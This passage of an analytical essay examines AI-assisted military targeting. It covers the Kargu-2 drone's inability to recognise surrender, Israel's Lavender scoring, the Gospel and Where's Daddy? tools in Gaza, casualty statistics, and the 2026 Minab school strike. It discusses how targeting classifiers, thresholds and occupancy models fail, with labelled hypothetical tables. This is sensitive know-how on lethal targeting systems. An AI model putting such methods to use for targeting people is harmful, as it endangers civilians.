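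Nasu suggests that a machine might at least detect a person abandoning a weapon, particularly if it already selects targets by looking for weapons. This would save some lives. But a weapon on the ground is another proxy, since a person can drop a weapon without surrendering or surrender while still carrying one.

| What the camera records | The person may still be a lawful target | The person may be protected |
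|---|---|---|
| A fighter drops a rifle | Wants to run faster or pick up another weapon | Is giving up |
| A fighter keeps a rifle | Is withdrawing to fight again | Has raised both hands with the rifle still on its strap, or is too badly hurt to remove it |
| A fighter lies still | Is taking cover or aiming | Is unconscious |
| No weapon is visible | Is a fighter with a pistol under a jacket | Is a medic or a civilian |

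A better camera would help with the rifle strap but not with internal bleeding, which Nasu says image processing may miss. People watching the same video would miss it too, but they can consider what happened earlier, such as a man waving a cloth a minute before, and hold off if they are unsure. The operator can abort only while the radio link works. Without it, only the onboard software can break off the attack. The Kargu cruises at 20 metres a second and covers 200 metres in ten seconds, so a soldier who notices it late has little time to make any sign.

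Nasu's main remedy is to restrict such drones to places where commanders expect no civilians and have taken every feasible precaution to keep them out. This would remove most of the risk of mistaking a farmer with a rifle for a fighter, but it would not protect a fighter who surrenders. It may also have been impractical around Tripoli, because civilians were still living where the retreat took place. On 3 June 2020, explosions in Qasr Bin Ghashir killed 17 civilians in or near their homes, during heavy fighting that ended with the withdrawal of Haftar's forces. The Panel could not identify the munitions, and no evidence connects the deaths to a Kargu-2.

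Nasu concludes that using a drone while knowing that it cannot spare people who are out of the fight may amount to an order to give no quarter, which the law of armed conflict forbids. One objection is that the law allows armies to shell enemy troops, although artillery cannot recognise surrender either. Nasu also asks why a drone that attacks selectively should count as less humane than shelling. But gunners firing at a distant position often cannot see the people there, whereas a Kargu-2 dives at a person its camera has in sight. Article 41 protects anyone the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. If a commander releases a camera-guided weapon whose software ignores raised hands, it is hard to excuse the attack on the grounds that nobody saw them.

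## Lavender and the scoring of people in Gaza

Lavender is the Israeli military's system for rating how likely people in Gaza are to be militants. Several people who used it have talked about it publicly, whereas no operator has publicly described how the Kargu-2 chose its targets in Libya. No outsider has examined Lavender. Its users say it was a decision-support system and that an officer usually took about 20 seconds to approve a name.

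The main source is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that the journalist Yuval Abraham published on 3 April with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. McKernan and Davies reported the same findings in the Guardian that day in *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024). Their article adds no new witnesses, because Abraham had shared the six accounts with the paper before publication, according to the text reprinted by Ednews. Much of the detail comes from one senior officer, whom Abraham calls B.

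### Why the army wanted more names

The officers said that in earlier wars the army attacked militants in their homes only if they were senior. For each one, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that he was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and phone number, and find out when he was at home. Intelligence staff could do this for a few dozen men. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as this kind of target, whatever his rank. There were tens of thousands of them, and B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

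Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA, had developed Lavender, a tool that could supply the missing names. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, had argued for such a "target machine" in a 2021 book, *The Human-Machine Team*, which called human staff a bottleneck in finding and approving targets. Lavender had previously been an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

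### How the scoring worked

Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers gave it data on known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it learned which features they shared. It then looked for those features in the rest of the population and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.

Human Rights Watch (2024) identified Lavender's probable method from a February 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200. The officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology.

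Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which the developers have confirmed examples of only one category, here known militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, a group made up mostly of civilians but also of some unidentified militants, whom the program is meant to find. It learns what distinguishes the known militants from the rest and ranks the unlabelled people by their resemblance to them. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about Lavender, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes the score as this statistical likeness converted to a scale of 1 to 100.

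To convert a likeness score into a probability, the developers would need to know what share of the unlabelled people are militants, which is part of what they are trying to find out. Without that figure, a score of 80 might belong to a group in which 95% are militants or one in which 40% are. The developers also can't calculate a false positive rate from the training data, because it contains no confirmed civilians. The NSA's analysts dealt with this in the SKYNET experiment by assuming that the users of randomly chosen phones were innocent. The alternative is to check a sample of the results by hand.

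The features Lavender measured are not publicly known. News reports usually take their examples from Sariel's book, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses frequently. But the book does not name Lavender, and Sariel wrote of "hundreds and thousands" of possible features, some of which the machine would find automatically.

If Lavender did use changes of phone and address, the war would have made them much less informative. On 13 October 2023 the military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south, and any family that obeyed changed its address. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that people in a devastated territory may also replace a phone or borrow a relative's just to cope. Behavior that was suspicious in September could be ordinary by November, and a model trained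 on pre-war records would not account for the change unless someone retrained it.

### A threshold that moved

The officer who gave the 2023 lecture said his unit ranked the results and then decided where to set the threshold. B. said the threshold changed constantly during the war, which changed the number of names on the list. Four of the six officers said the list had about 37,000 names at its peak, or 1.6% of Gaza's population.

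B. said that superiors shouted at the officers to bring more targets, and that on days when targets ran out, the army lowered its threshold for attacking. The lower threshold sometimes included police officers and civil defence personnel, who he believed helped the Hamas government but hardly endangered Israeli soldiers.

On this account, the army needed a certain number of targets and changed its definition of a militant to reach that number. People just below the old threshold resembled known militants less than those above it, so each time the army lowered the threshold, the people it added were probably misidentified more often than those already listed.

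### Wrong examples and second-hand phones

Some mistakes came from the training data. A source who had worked with the data science team said that it used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. Gaza's civil defence does firefighting and rescue work, so its staff have distinctive habits such as calling one another at all hours and hurrying to places that have just been bombed. A classifier trained on data that labels them as militants will tend to flag other rescue workers, and perhaps ambulance drivers too. The source said the loose definition brought in many people with "a civilian communication profile".

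Some of the errors would have happened even with correct labels. Police officers and militants' relatives often communicate with the same people as militants do. Other residents had the same name and nickname as an operative, or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

B. thought that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones. A Hamas member would give his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, and the army would bomb that man in his house with his family. In such a case the classifier could have been right that the phone's previous owner was a militant, but the record of who had the phone was outdated. A more accurate classifier would not have corrected that record. A critical source said that in wartime, Palestinians changed phones so often that no automatic method could reliably match numbers to people.

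Lavender also marked some minors, according to one source, who said that operatives were normally over 17 but that this was not a condition.

### Twenty seconds per name

Officers at first checked whether Lavender had confused one person with another. Later, B. said, they checked only that a junior suspect was a man. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the system had probably made a mistake. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked dozens a day. He felt he contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". If the target was male, the officers could have him bombed, subject to an estimate of how many civilians would die with him. The army then used tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", to learn when he came home.

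This check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife but not one he had given to his brother. Most of the people the officers described as wrongly flagged, such as policemen, rescue workers, brothers and namesakes, would also have been men, so officers would have approved them as targets.

A 20-second check of all 37,000 names would take one officer about 206 hours, or five ordinary working weeks. Spending an hour on each name would have taken a hundred officers about a month of twelve-hour days. Under Wolf's test of feasibility, the time required counts against the precaution, but each wrong name could lead to the bombing of a family home. The extra time would have helped only if the officer had fresh information, such as a recent call that revealed who was using the phone.

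One of the six defended the shortcut. He said that in war there is no time to build a case against every target, so an army should spend its time on senior commanders and accept a margin of error with junior militants. This argument is stronger for men about to attack, when a delay might get people killed, than for men at home whose military importance was so low that another source called them "garbage targets". B. had a different reason for trusting Lavender. Everyone in the room had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. His worry about the soldier's judgment is fair, but it does not justify dropping the check on Lavender.

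The officers disagree about how long the practice lasted. One, called E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Others said the army approved automatic use of the lists about two weeks into the war, and that tens of thousands of names went into the tracking systems some weeks later. The officers may have worked in different units or misremembered the dates. Their disagreement makes it harder to estimate how many attacks followed from such a check, but gives little reason to doubt their descriptions of the check itself.

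### What the 10% error measured

Before the army approved automatic use, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender. They concluded that it had correctly identified 90% as affiliated with Hamas. The reported 10% error is therefore a share of the people flagged (a precision of 90%), not of everyone scored. If Lavender had wrongly flagged 10% of Gaza's population, the list would have contained about 230,000 names, six times as many as at its peak.

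A 10% error rate across 37,000 names means that about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Those 3,700 would be about 0.16% of all the civilians in Gaza, a false positive rate of one in 600. That rate would be very good for narrowing down a search, and far better than anything the SKYNET slides suggest. But the officers say that the army treated the list almost as a set of orders, and in that case the number of people wrongly listed matters more than the rate. Nobody outside the military knows how many of the 3,700 it attacked.

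The 10% figure is uncertain, mostly because it is unclear what the staff counted as correct. +972 Magazine reports in one place that they checked the sample for affiliation with Hamas, and in another that the wrong 10% were not members of its military wing, which is a different test. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil servants, and working for a government does not by itself make someone a lawful target. One source asked whether an unpaid helper or a former member counted as an operative and called the boundary vague. If the staff counted police as correct, the share of people on the list whom Israel could not lawfully attack was higher than 10%. It could also have been lower, for instance if they rejected members of Islamic Jihad for not belonging to Hamas.

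The staff also needed independent information to check the names against. Israel had not tracked junior militants closely, so the staff may have had little information about many people in the sample beyond the data used to score them. Checking the same phone records again would tend to confirm the original score.

The table shows how much these doubts could matter. Only the first row uses the reported figures alone, and the others add invented assumptions.

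| Assumption | Share of names wrong | Wrong names out of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The sample result holds for the whole list | 10% | 3,700 |
| The sample had 300 people, allowing for chance | 7–14% | 2,600–5,200 |
| Another 10% of the names were civilian Hamas employees whom the staff counted as correct | 20% | 7,400 |
| The staff tested a list of 20,000, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 names, 30% of them wrong | 19% | 7,100 |

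The size of the sample is the smallest of these problems. The last row matters more, because a test result at one threshold does not apply to a lower one, and the officers do not say that anyone repeated the test when the threshold moved. The sample also would not have detected phones that later passed to other people. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* adds that the figure comes from an internal assessment that no independent body has audited.

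Even if Lavender was right about 90% of the people it marked, using it would still raise legal problems. Human Rights Watch objects that a suspicion score reverses the legal presumption that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, though lawyers could argue about whether a one-in-ten chance of error counts as doubt. The duty to verify targets is harder to avoid, because an army that knows one name in ten is wrong also knows that checking would find some of the mistakes.

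### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the officers' account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called some of the claims "baseless in fact" and attributed others to a flawed understanding of its directives and international law. The IDF denied using any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and further restrictions in the IDF's directives.

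In the rest of the statement, the IDF said that Hamas places its fighters and weapons among civilians, whom it uses as human shields, and that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets. It said that commanders assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually and do not strike when the harm would be excessive. It said that unguided bombs are standard weapons that trained pilots can drop precisely, and that a clear majority of its munitions were guided. It denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In a separate reply to +972 Magazine, it called its AI "auxiliary tools" that help officers incriminate targets.

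The IDF's denial that any system tries to predict who is a terrorist is difficult to reconcile with a lecture given in February 2023 by the head of AI at Unit 8200. Speaking before the war and with no accusation to answer, he described a tool that rated people by their likelihood of belonging to a militant group. Such a rating is a prediction even if, as the IDF could reply, the tool was not Lavender or a rating only becomes an identification when an analyst confirms it. Calling Lavender a database does not settle the matter, since a database can store a score for each person.

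Both sides accept that Lavender exists and that it combines several kinds of intelligence about suspected members of armed groups, and neither claims that it launched attacks by itself. UPI (2024) reported that an IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended Lavender's use on 7 April 2024. The IDF had acknowledged in November 2023 that it used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

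The IDF and the six officers disagree about what happened between the list and the approval. In its reply, the IDF sets out what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. The officers say the army authorised the shortcut after its sample check, so the two accounts cannot be reconciled by assuming that the officers broke the rules. In its 2024 statement, the IDF does not mention a sample check or give its own error figure.

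### New testimony in 2026

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. The film, which the Guardian co-produced, draws on interviews with 24 anonymous soldiers and intelligence personnel, according to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026).

One interviewee put Lavender's margin of error at 15% and said it had identified 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers as belonging to Hamas members, according to The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*. He said it had "certainly" recommended thousands of people who were not members. If the 15% applies to the phone numbers, 9,000 to 10,500 of them were wrong. These figures do not necessarily contradict the earlier ones, since 37,000 people with slightly under two phone numbers each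 would have about as many. The higher error could reflect a lower threshold, a later date, a stricter definition of a member or the interviewee's rough memory.

The Times of Israel criticises *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) for omitting most speakers' roles, which makes it hard to tell who saw what they describe. It also found that some subtitles were more definite than the spoken Hebrew. The interviewee says that an elderly woman and her family died in a strike based on Lavender's analysis, but the film gives no date, place or second source. If the woman was the target, either the check for a male voice failed or nobody made it. Abraham and Szor present the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional, so they had an argument to make when they chose what to include.

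The IDF answered in a 10-page document on 1 October. According to Fabian's *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*, it said that AI had "never independently selected targets" and that only authorised intelligence officers identify them. It again described Lavender as a database that assists analysts, and argued that the interviewees had mostly worked in the early intelligence stages and knew little of how commanders approved strikes. An Israeli military source quoted in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* listed the later stages as operational planning, legal review, a commander's authorisation and a further assessment if new information arrived.

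This argument has some force when applied to the film's claims about how many civilian deaths commanders approved, but less when applied to Lavender, because deciding whether a man is a militant is part of the intelligence stage, where these witnesses worked. A planner or lawyer at a later stage could have caught a wrong name only by re-examining who the man was. The military source said that legal advisers do review the intelligence, but did not say how long they spend on it or how often they reject a name. According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), the film-makers reply that their sources included people who took part in final authorisations, and that they checked testimony against classified documents and interviewed more than 100 people.

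*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by an analyst at the British defence institute RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. The worksheets from the sample check alone, if anyone kept them, would answer many questions. They would contain the definition of an operative that the staff applied, the threshold they tested and the evidence they used to decide that nine in ten names were correct.

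## Choosing buildings, homes and moments to strike in Gaza

To attack a man on Lavender's list, the Israeli military also needed a building, a time when he was inside it and an estimate of who else was there. In the war that began in October 2023, it used software for all three. Officers used the software as decision support and approved the strikes, but often nobody had looked at the house first.

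### The Gospel and the supply of targets

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures to attack. The Israeli military launched it in early 2021, according to *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*, an Associated Press investigation published in the Irish Examiner. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, based on interviews with seven current and former Israeli intelligence staff, says its recommended targets include the homes of suspected militants. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) also lists tunnels, other military sites and "power targets", such as high-rises, which intelligence sources said the army bombed to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably learns in the same way as Lavender, but less is known about how the Gospel works.

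The best-known figures on the Gospel's speed come from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military. He said in 2023 that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the war of May 2021 a "machine" using AI produced 100 a day. Kochavi was describing the Targets Administrative Division, a unit of hundreds of officers and soldiers the army set up in 2019. He did not name the Gospel, though news reports usually apply his figures to it. Some of the increase therefore came from extra staff, and some from comparing slow years with eleven days of war.

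Even 100 targets a day would not have been enough in 2023, when the military said it attacked 15,000 in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) put the total at more than 22,000 by mid-December. Either the system had become much faster or most of the targets came from elsewhere. One other source was a bank of targets that officers had researched before the war. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that the air force used up much of this bank within days. Five officers said that many of their colleagues were then encouraged to propose a certain number of new targets each day.

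Reviewers spent less time on each target. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer, told the AP that up to 20 people had once needed a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike, but that the military was now approving hundreds a week. A member of the targets division told +972 Magazine that the division's staff worked from a checklist and felt the army judged them by how many targets they produced.

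A hurried review is especially risky when the target is a home. A rocket launcher is a military objective wherever it stands, but the law presumes that a home is civilian, and the sources said that no military activity took place in most of the bombed homes. The only reason to attack such a house was the man who lived there, so the justification for the strike depended on whether he was inside.

### Waiting for a phone to come home

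Where's Daddy? was one of several programs that alerted an officer when a listed man seemed to have entered his family's home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that tracks phones to do this, but could not confirm other technical details. The remaining details come from the officers who told +972 Magazine about Lavender. They said that surveillance records could link everyone in Gaza to a house, which made men easier to find at home than anywhere else. One said he had once added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

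The program tracked phones, so an officer had to assume that the listed man was carrying his. If he had given it to his brother, the alert came when the brother went home. The location was also approximate. Kingsley describes a common method in which software flagged a phone when it appeared to be in roughly the same place as its owner's address. In a dense street, that area can include several families. Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to the phone's calls to check whether they had found the right man, which could reveal that someone else was using it. But the amount of checking varied by unit.

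Some strikes relied on information that was hours old. One source told +972 Magazine about a target who was at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., he had moved to another house with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Kingsley reports a similar case from mid-November 2023, in which officers had last checked on a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours before the strike. The strike killed two women, but the money changer survived because he had left. The two accounts might describe the same strike. However, eight officers told Kingsley that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the attack, and three of +972 Magazine's sources had seen the army bomb a family's home when the target was out.

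A phone call or a drone overhead might have shown that the man had gone. According to one source, officers sometimes checked again and sometimes considered it enough that he had been there in the last few hours. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save the expensive ones. The unguided bombs usually brought down the whole house, so the people who had stayed behind could die even though the target was gone.

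A strike can go wrong even when each assumption behind it is fairly reliable. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of four assumptions holds nine times in ten: the man is a militant, the phone is with him, the software has matched it to the right house, and he is still there when the bomb falls. If the errors are independent, all four hold in only 66% of strikes. The real figure is unknown, partly because the army stopped checking the results of strikes on junior militants. The officers said the air force told them whether the building had been hit, but not whether the man had died.

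### Estimating who else was inside

Before a strike, officers had to estimate how many civilians it would kill. In earlier campaigns, they had often kept the target building under surveillance. Seventeen soldiers and officials told Kingsley that in this war officers routinely used a simple model instead.

The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks. It counted the working phones in each and compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels to estimate what share of the residents had stayed. It assumed that people had left each building at the same rate as the rest of the sector. If half of a sector's residents had left, a house with ten pre-war residents was therefore counted as holding five people.

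The pre-war figures may also have been out of date. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data on the same 620 blocks, apparently published by mistake, in the source code of an Israeli military website. Its population figures matched a ten-year-old census, though Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military had used them for.

Power cuts and network failures made it look as if people had left when their phones had stopped working. A more basic problem was that people in danger tend to gather together. If 100 houses have ten residents each and half of the people leave, the model puts five people in every house, and its total of 500 is correct. But if those who stayed have gathered in 20 of the houses, each of those holds 25 people and the other 80 are empty. An officer who waits for an alert that someone has come home will attack only occupied houses, where the model's estimate is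 one fifth of the true number.

On 16 November 2023 the Israeli military hit a three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City. It said it was aiming at a Hamas tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in the house before the war. Two surviving brothers told the Times that 52 people were there that day and that at least 42 died. Kingsley infers from the model's method that it would have predicted only a handful of occupants, because most of the neighbourhood had left by then. The military did not answer questions about the model. Officers sometimes used a more careful method, which was to trace the phones of the pre-war residents, in this case 16 people. That might have suggested the house was empty, because reception had failed across Gaza several hours earlier.

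From November, senior American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing badly wrong estimates. Analysts in Israel's air force urged colleagues to use drones to look for civilians, but internal assessments record little or no action for at least several weeks.

Sources disagreed about the accuracy of the collateral damage estimates. In +972 Magazine's 2023 investigation, one said, "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home." A source in its 2024 investigation said the model "was not connected to reality". The 2023 investigation drew partly on former personnel, who may have been thinking of earlier wars. Kingsley's larger group of witnesses supports the 2024 source's view.

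Israel had made this kind of mistake before the Gospel existed. In November 2019 an airstrike on the home of Rasmi Abu Malhous, whom Israel called an Islamic Jihad commander, killed him and eight members of his family, including five children. The National's *Israeli army admits error over deadly Gaza attack* reports that the army had thought the house was a military compound and expected no harm to civilians.

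### How many deaths the rules allowed

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was one of the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars, Kingsley writes, officers often had to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians. They could sometimes risk five deaths, but rarely ten or more. +972 Magazine's sources had already given similar limits of 15 or 20 for a junior militant. B., the senior officer who described Lavender, said the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. For a few Hamas commanders, the army approved strikes it expected to kill more than 100 civilians.

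A second order, on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, but the leadership removed this limit two days later. From 5 November, stricter rules required officers to get special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat.

RUSI notes that in Iraq and Afghanistan the United States used a fixed limit on civilian casualties similar to Israel's. The American numbers were far lower. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the war against Islamic State, said that the figure was typically zero for a low-level commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. A fixed number fits poorly with the rule of proportionality, which requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm against the value of the particular target. The Israeli military says it does this for each strike, while +972 Magazine's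 sources say that the fixed number replaced this assessment for junior militants.

If the estimate was too low, a strike could exceed the limit without the officer knowing. In the invented neighbourhood above, an officer with a limit of 20 would see an estimate of five and approve a strike on a house with 25 people in it.

The rules could also lead to many deaths when the data contained no known error. In 2014 Israel bombed the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, an Islamic Jihad commander, after telephoning neighbours and firing a small warning projectile at the roof. Everyone escaped, including him. The order of 7 October made such warnings optional, and on 10 October 2023 the military dropped a guided one-ton bomb without warning on a house he was visiting. It killed al-Najjar, the intended target, and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby.

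### A bad translation and a list of students

The AP's February 2025 investigation describes errors made earlier in the process, when the military was deciding who or what to target. It draws on interviews with six current and former members of the Israeli army. One intelligence officer said the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, which staff could then compare with the output of the military's own targeting systems.

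He had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military says that an Arabic speaker must review any translated conversation used to identify a target. But *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) explains that a person's profile shows who called whom and when, while hearing the original audio takes an extra step. An officer in a hurry could skip that step. Speech software can also invent words, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its Whisper model sometimes adds violent language that nobody used. However, company records seen by the AP do not identify which OpenAI models the military had.

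The same officer said that a system had misidentified a list of high school students as potential militants. Being on a school list has no bearing on whether someone is a militant, and a person who read the list would probably have noticed the mistake. The Irish Examiner's version does not say whether anyone caught this error, or the other one the officer described, before a strike. It also does not link either error to a particular attack or death, so they are evidence of weaknesses in the process rather than of known casualties.

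Another soldier described a house that software might flag because its owner had links to Hamas, although the owner lived elsewhere. He said that people must confirm who is inside before an attack. Mimran doubted that they would always check, because some might be lazy and others might be afraid of contradicting the machine and being wrong.

Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that its cloud and AI services had been used to target or harm people in Gaza, according to Fortune. This does not refute the officer's account of his own work with the system.

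### Accuracy and purpose

Human Rights Watch concludes that phone location data cannot establish that a specific person is in a place at a specific time, because people in a war change phones and numbers. It also says that neither of the two usual methods, phone towers and GPS, is accurate enough on its own for a precision attack. This second point is weaker, because officers told Kingsley that by hacking a handset they could sometimes learn how many floors its owner had climbed and which way he was facing, and could listen to the people around him. The military could locate some phones very precisely, but early in the war it often lacked the time or staff to do so for low-ranking men. Human Rights Watch also could not document when or where the army used the tools or what other intelligence it combined with them, so it assesses the methods but does not establish what went wrong in any particular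 strike.

The RUSI analyst Noah Sylvia faults the Israeli military for using AI to find more targets faster, when it could have used the same technology to choose them better. Used carefully, software could combine several independent sources on one person and show how certain the identification was. It could also show a planner how many civilians different bombs or locations would endanger, which could lead the planner to choose a smaller bomb or cancel the strike. Commanders would have to set a high threshold, understand how the system reached its result and feed the outcomes of past strikes back into it.

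The military similarly defended its AI tools, telling the AP that they make intelligence more accurate and produce targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy", and that they had often helped to minimise civilian casualties. It gave no figures. The claim may be true of some strikes, such as those where officers hacked a phone and heard children nearby, but it is hard to believe for strikes on junior militants if nobody counted the dead afterwards.

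The Where's Daddy? program illustrates Sylvia's argument. It detected when a man came home, so it could presumably also detect when he left, and officers could have used it to wait until he was away from his family. They would have found him less easily outdoors and would have missed some targets. The army chose to attack men at home because of its priorities, regardless of how well the tracking worked.

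Sylvia goes further and blames failures of accuracy "solely on human choices". This must be right in a sense, since people also chose the occupant model. But an officer who used that model very carefully would still have received a false number for the Malaka house. Sylvia saw no reason to doubt Israel's casualty estimates, given the quality of its intelligence, but he wrote nearly six months before Kingsley's investigation, which gives strong reasons for doubt.

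### Reading the death toll

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported on a classified Israeli military intelligence database. In May 2025, the database listed 8,900 named Hamas and Islamic Jihad fighters as dead or probably dead, according to ScheerPost's *Classified IDF Intel Reveals 83% of Palestinians Killed in Gaza Are Civilians* (2025). Gaza's Health Ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters, had counted 52,928 deaths. If all the dead not listed in the database were civilians, civilians made up 83% of the deaths.

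The phrase "at least" in the headline overstates how certain the figure is. Mediaite's *Leaked IDF Intelligence Reveals ‘Extreme Rate of Slaughter’ of Gaza Civilians* notes that the database leaves out dead fighters whom the army could not name, which makes the civilian share look too high. But the ministry's count probably misses people still under the rubble, as most of the Malaka family were, which could make the share look too low. The table uses invented sizes for both gaps.

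| Assumption | Fighters killed | All deaths | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported figures | 8,900 | 52,928 | 83% |
| 5,000 unnamed fighters also died | 13,900 | 52,928 | 74% |
| 10,000 more civilians died unrecorded | 8,900 | 62,928 | 86% |
| Both | 13,900 | 62,928 | 78% |

Israeli officials had generally claimed one or two civilian deaths for each fighter killed. Even at two civilians per fighter, about 17,600 fighters would have died, roughly twice as many as the database names. The army confirmed that the database exists but called the published figures "incorrect" without saying which ones, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Israeli data shows 83% of Gaza war dead are civilians*. The database is strong evidence that most of the dead were civilians, because it comes from Israel, which has a reason to count many fighters.

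The figures are much weaker evidence about software, because they cover 19 months of war and include deaths from shelling and ground fighting as well as airstrikes. A high civilian share also doesn't imply that the army often chose the wrong target. One of +972 Magazine's sources gave the example of a Hamas member at home with ten civilians. If a bomb kills all eleven, 91% of the dead are civilians, even though the software identified the target correctly. After the 2014 war, before the Gospel existed, an AP investigation found that about 89% of the people killed in airstrikes on family homes were unarmed residents.

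Comparing the periods before and after October 2023 does not isolate the effect of AI, because the army changed its strike rules and expanded its use of AI within weeks. It also gave fewer warnings and began attacking junior militants at home. Airwars counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period elsewhere. All these changes could have contributed to that number.

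The effects of faster targeting and looser rules also multiply. In a hypothetical case, an army makes 100 strikes a week that kill two civilians each, or 200 in all. Software that quadruples the number of strikes would alone raise the deaths to 800, and looser rules that triple the deaths per strike would alone raise them to 600. Together they would raise the deaths to 2,400, an increase of 2,200. The software alone accounts for 600 of these additional deaths and the rules alone for 400. The other 1,200 happen only because the army made both changes, so there is no single correct way to divide them between the two. The same applies to Gaza, where the order to pursue every junior fighter created the demand for automatic targeting, which in turn made the order feasible.

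Researchers could learn more from a record of how the army found each target, how many occupants it expected and how many people died in the strike. But 11 officers told Kingsley that the army rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in its own reviews. The American military has a similar gap. Asked about the 2024 strike in Iraq that killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a spokesperson told Airwars that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes.

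## The strike on the school in Minab, Iran, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The United States' record of the building was about ten years out of date. It described the building as part of a naval base belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force, as it had been before it became a school.

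The Minab strike is a borderline case of automated targeting. People had labelled the building as military, probably correctly at the time, and people approved the strike. No public evidence shows that software misidentified the school as a base or decided to attack it. But the label passed through the Maven Smart System, decision-support software for targeting that grew out of Project Maven, and officials say some officers expected Maven to flag this kind of error.

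### How the label went out of date

The school stood on the same block as the base and had once been part of it. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence had been put up between the building and the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. They also show that nearby watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation that draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, found that the dividing walls appeared complete by 2017.

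None of this changed the American record, because a stored label stays the same until someone corrects it. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that specialists designate a building as a target years in advance, under several layers of oversight. The building might then go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike.

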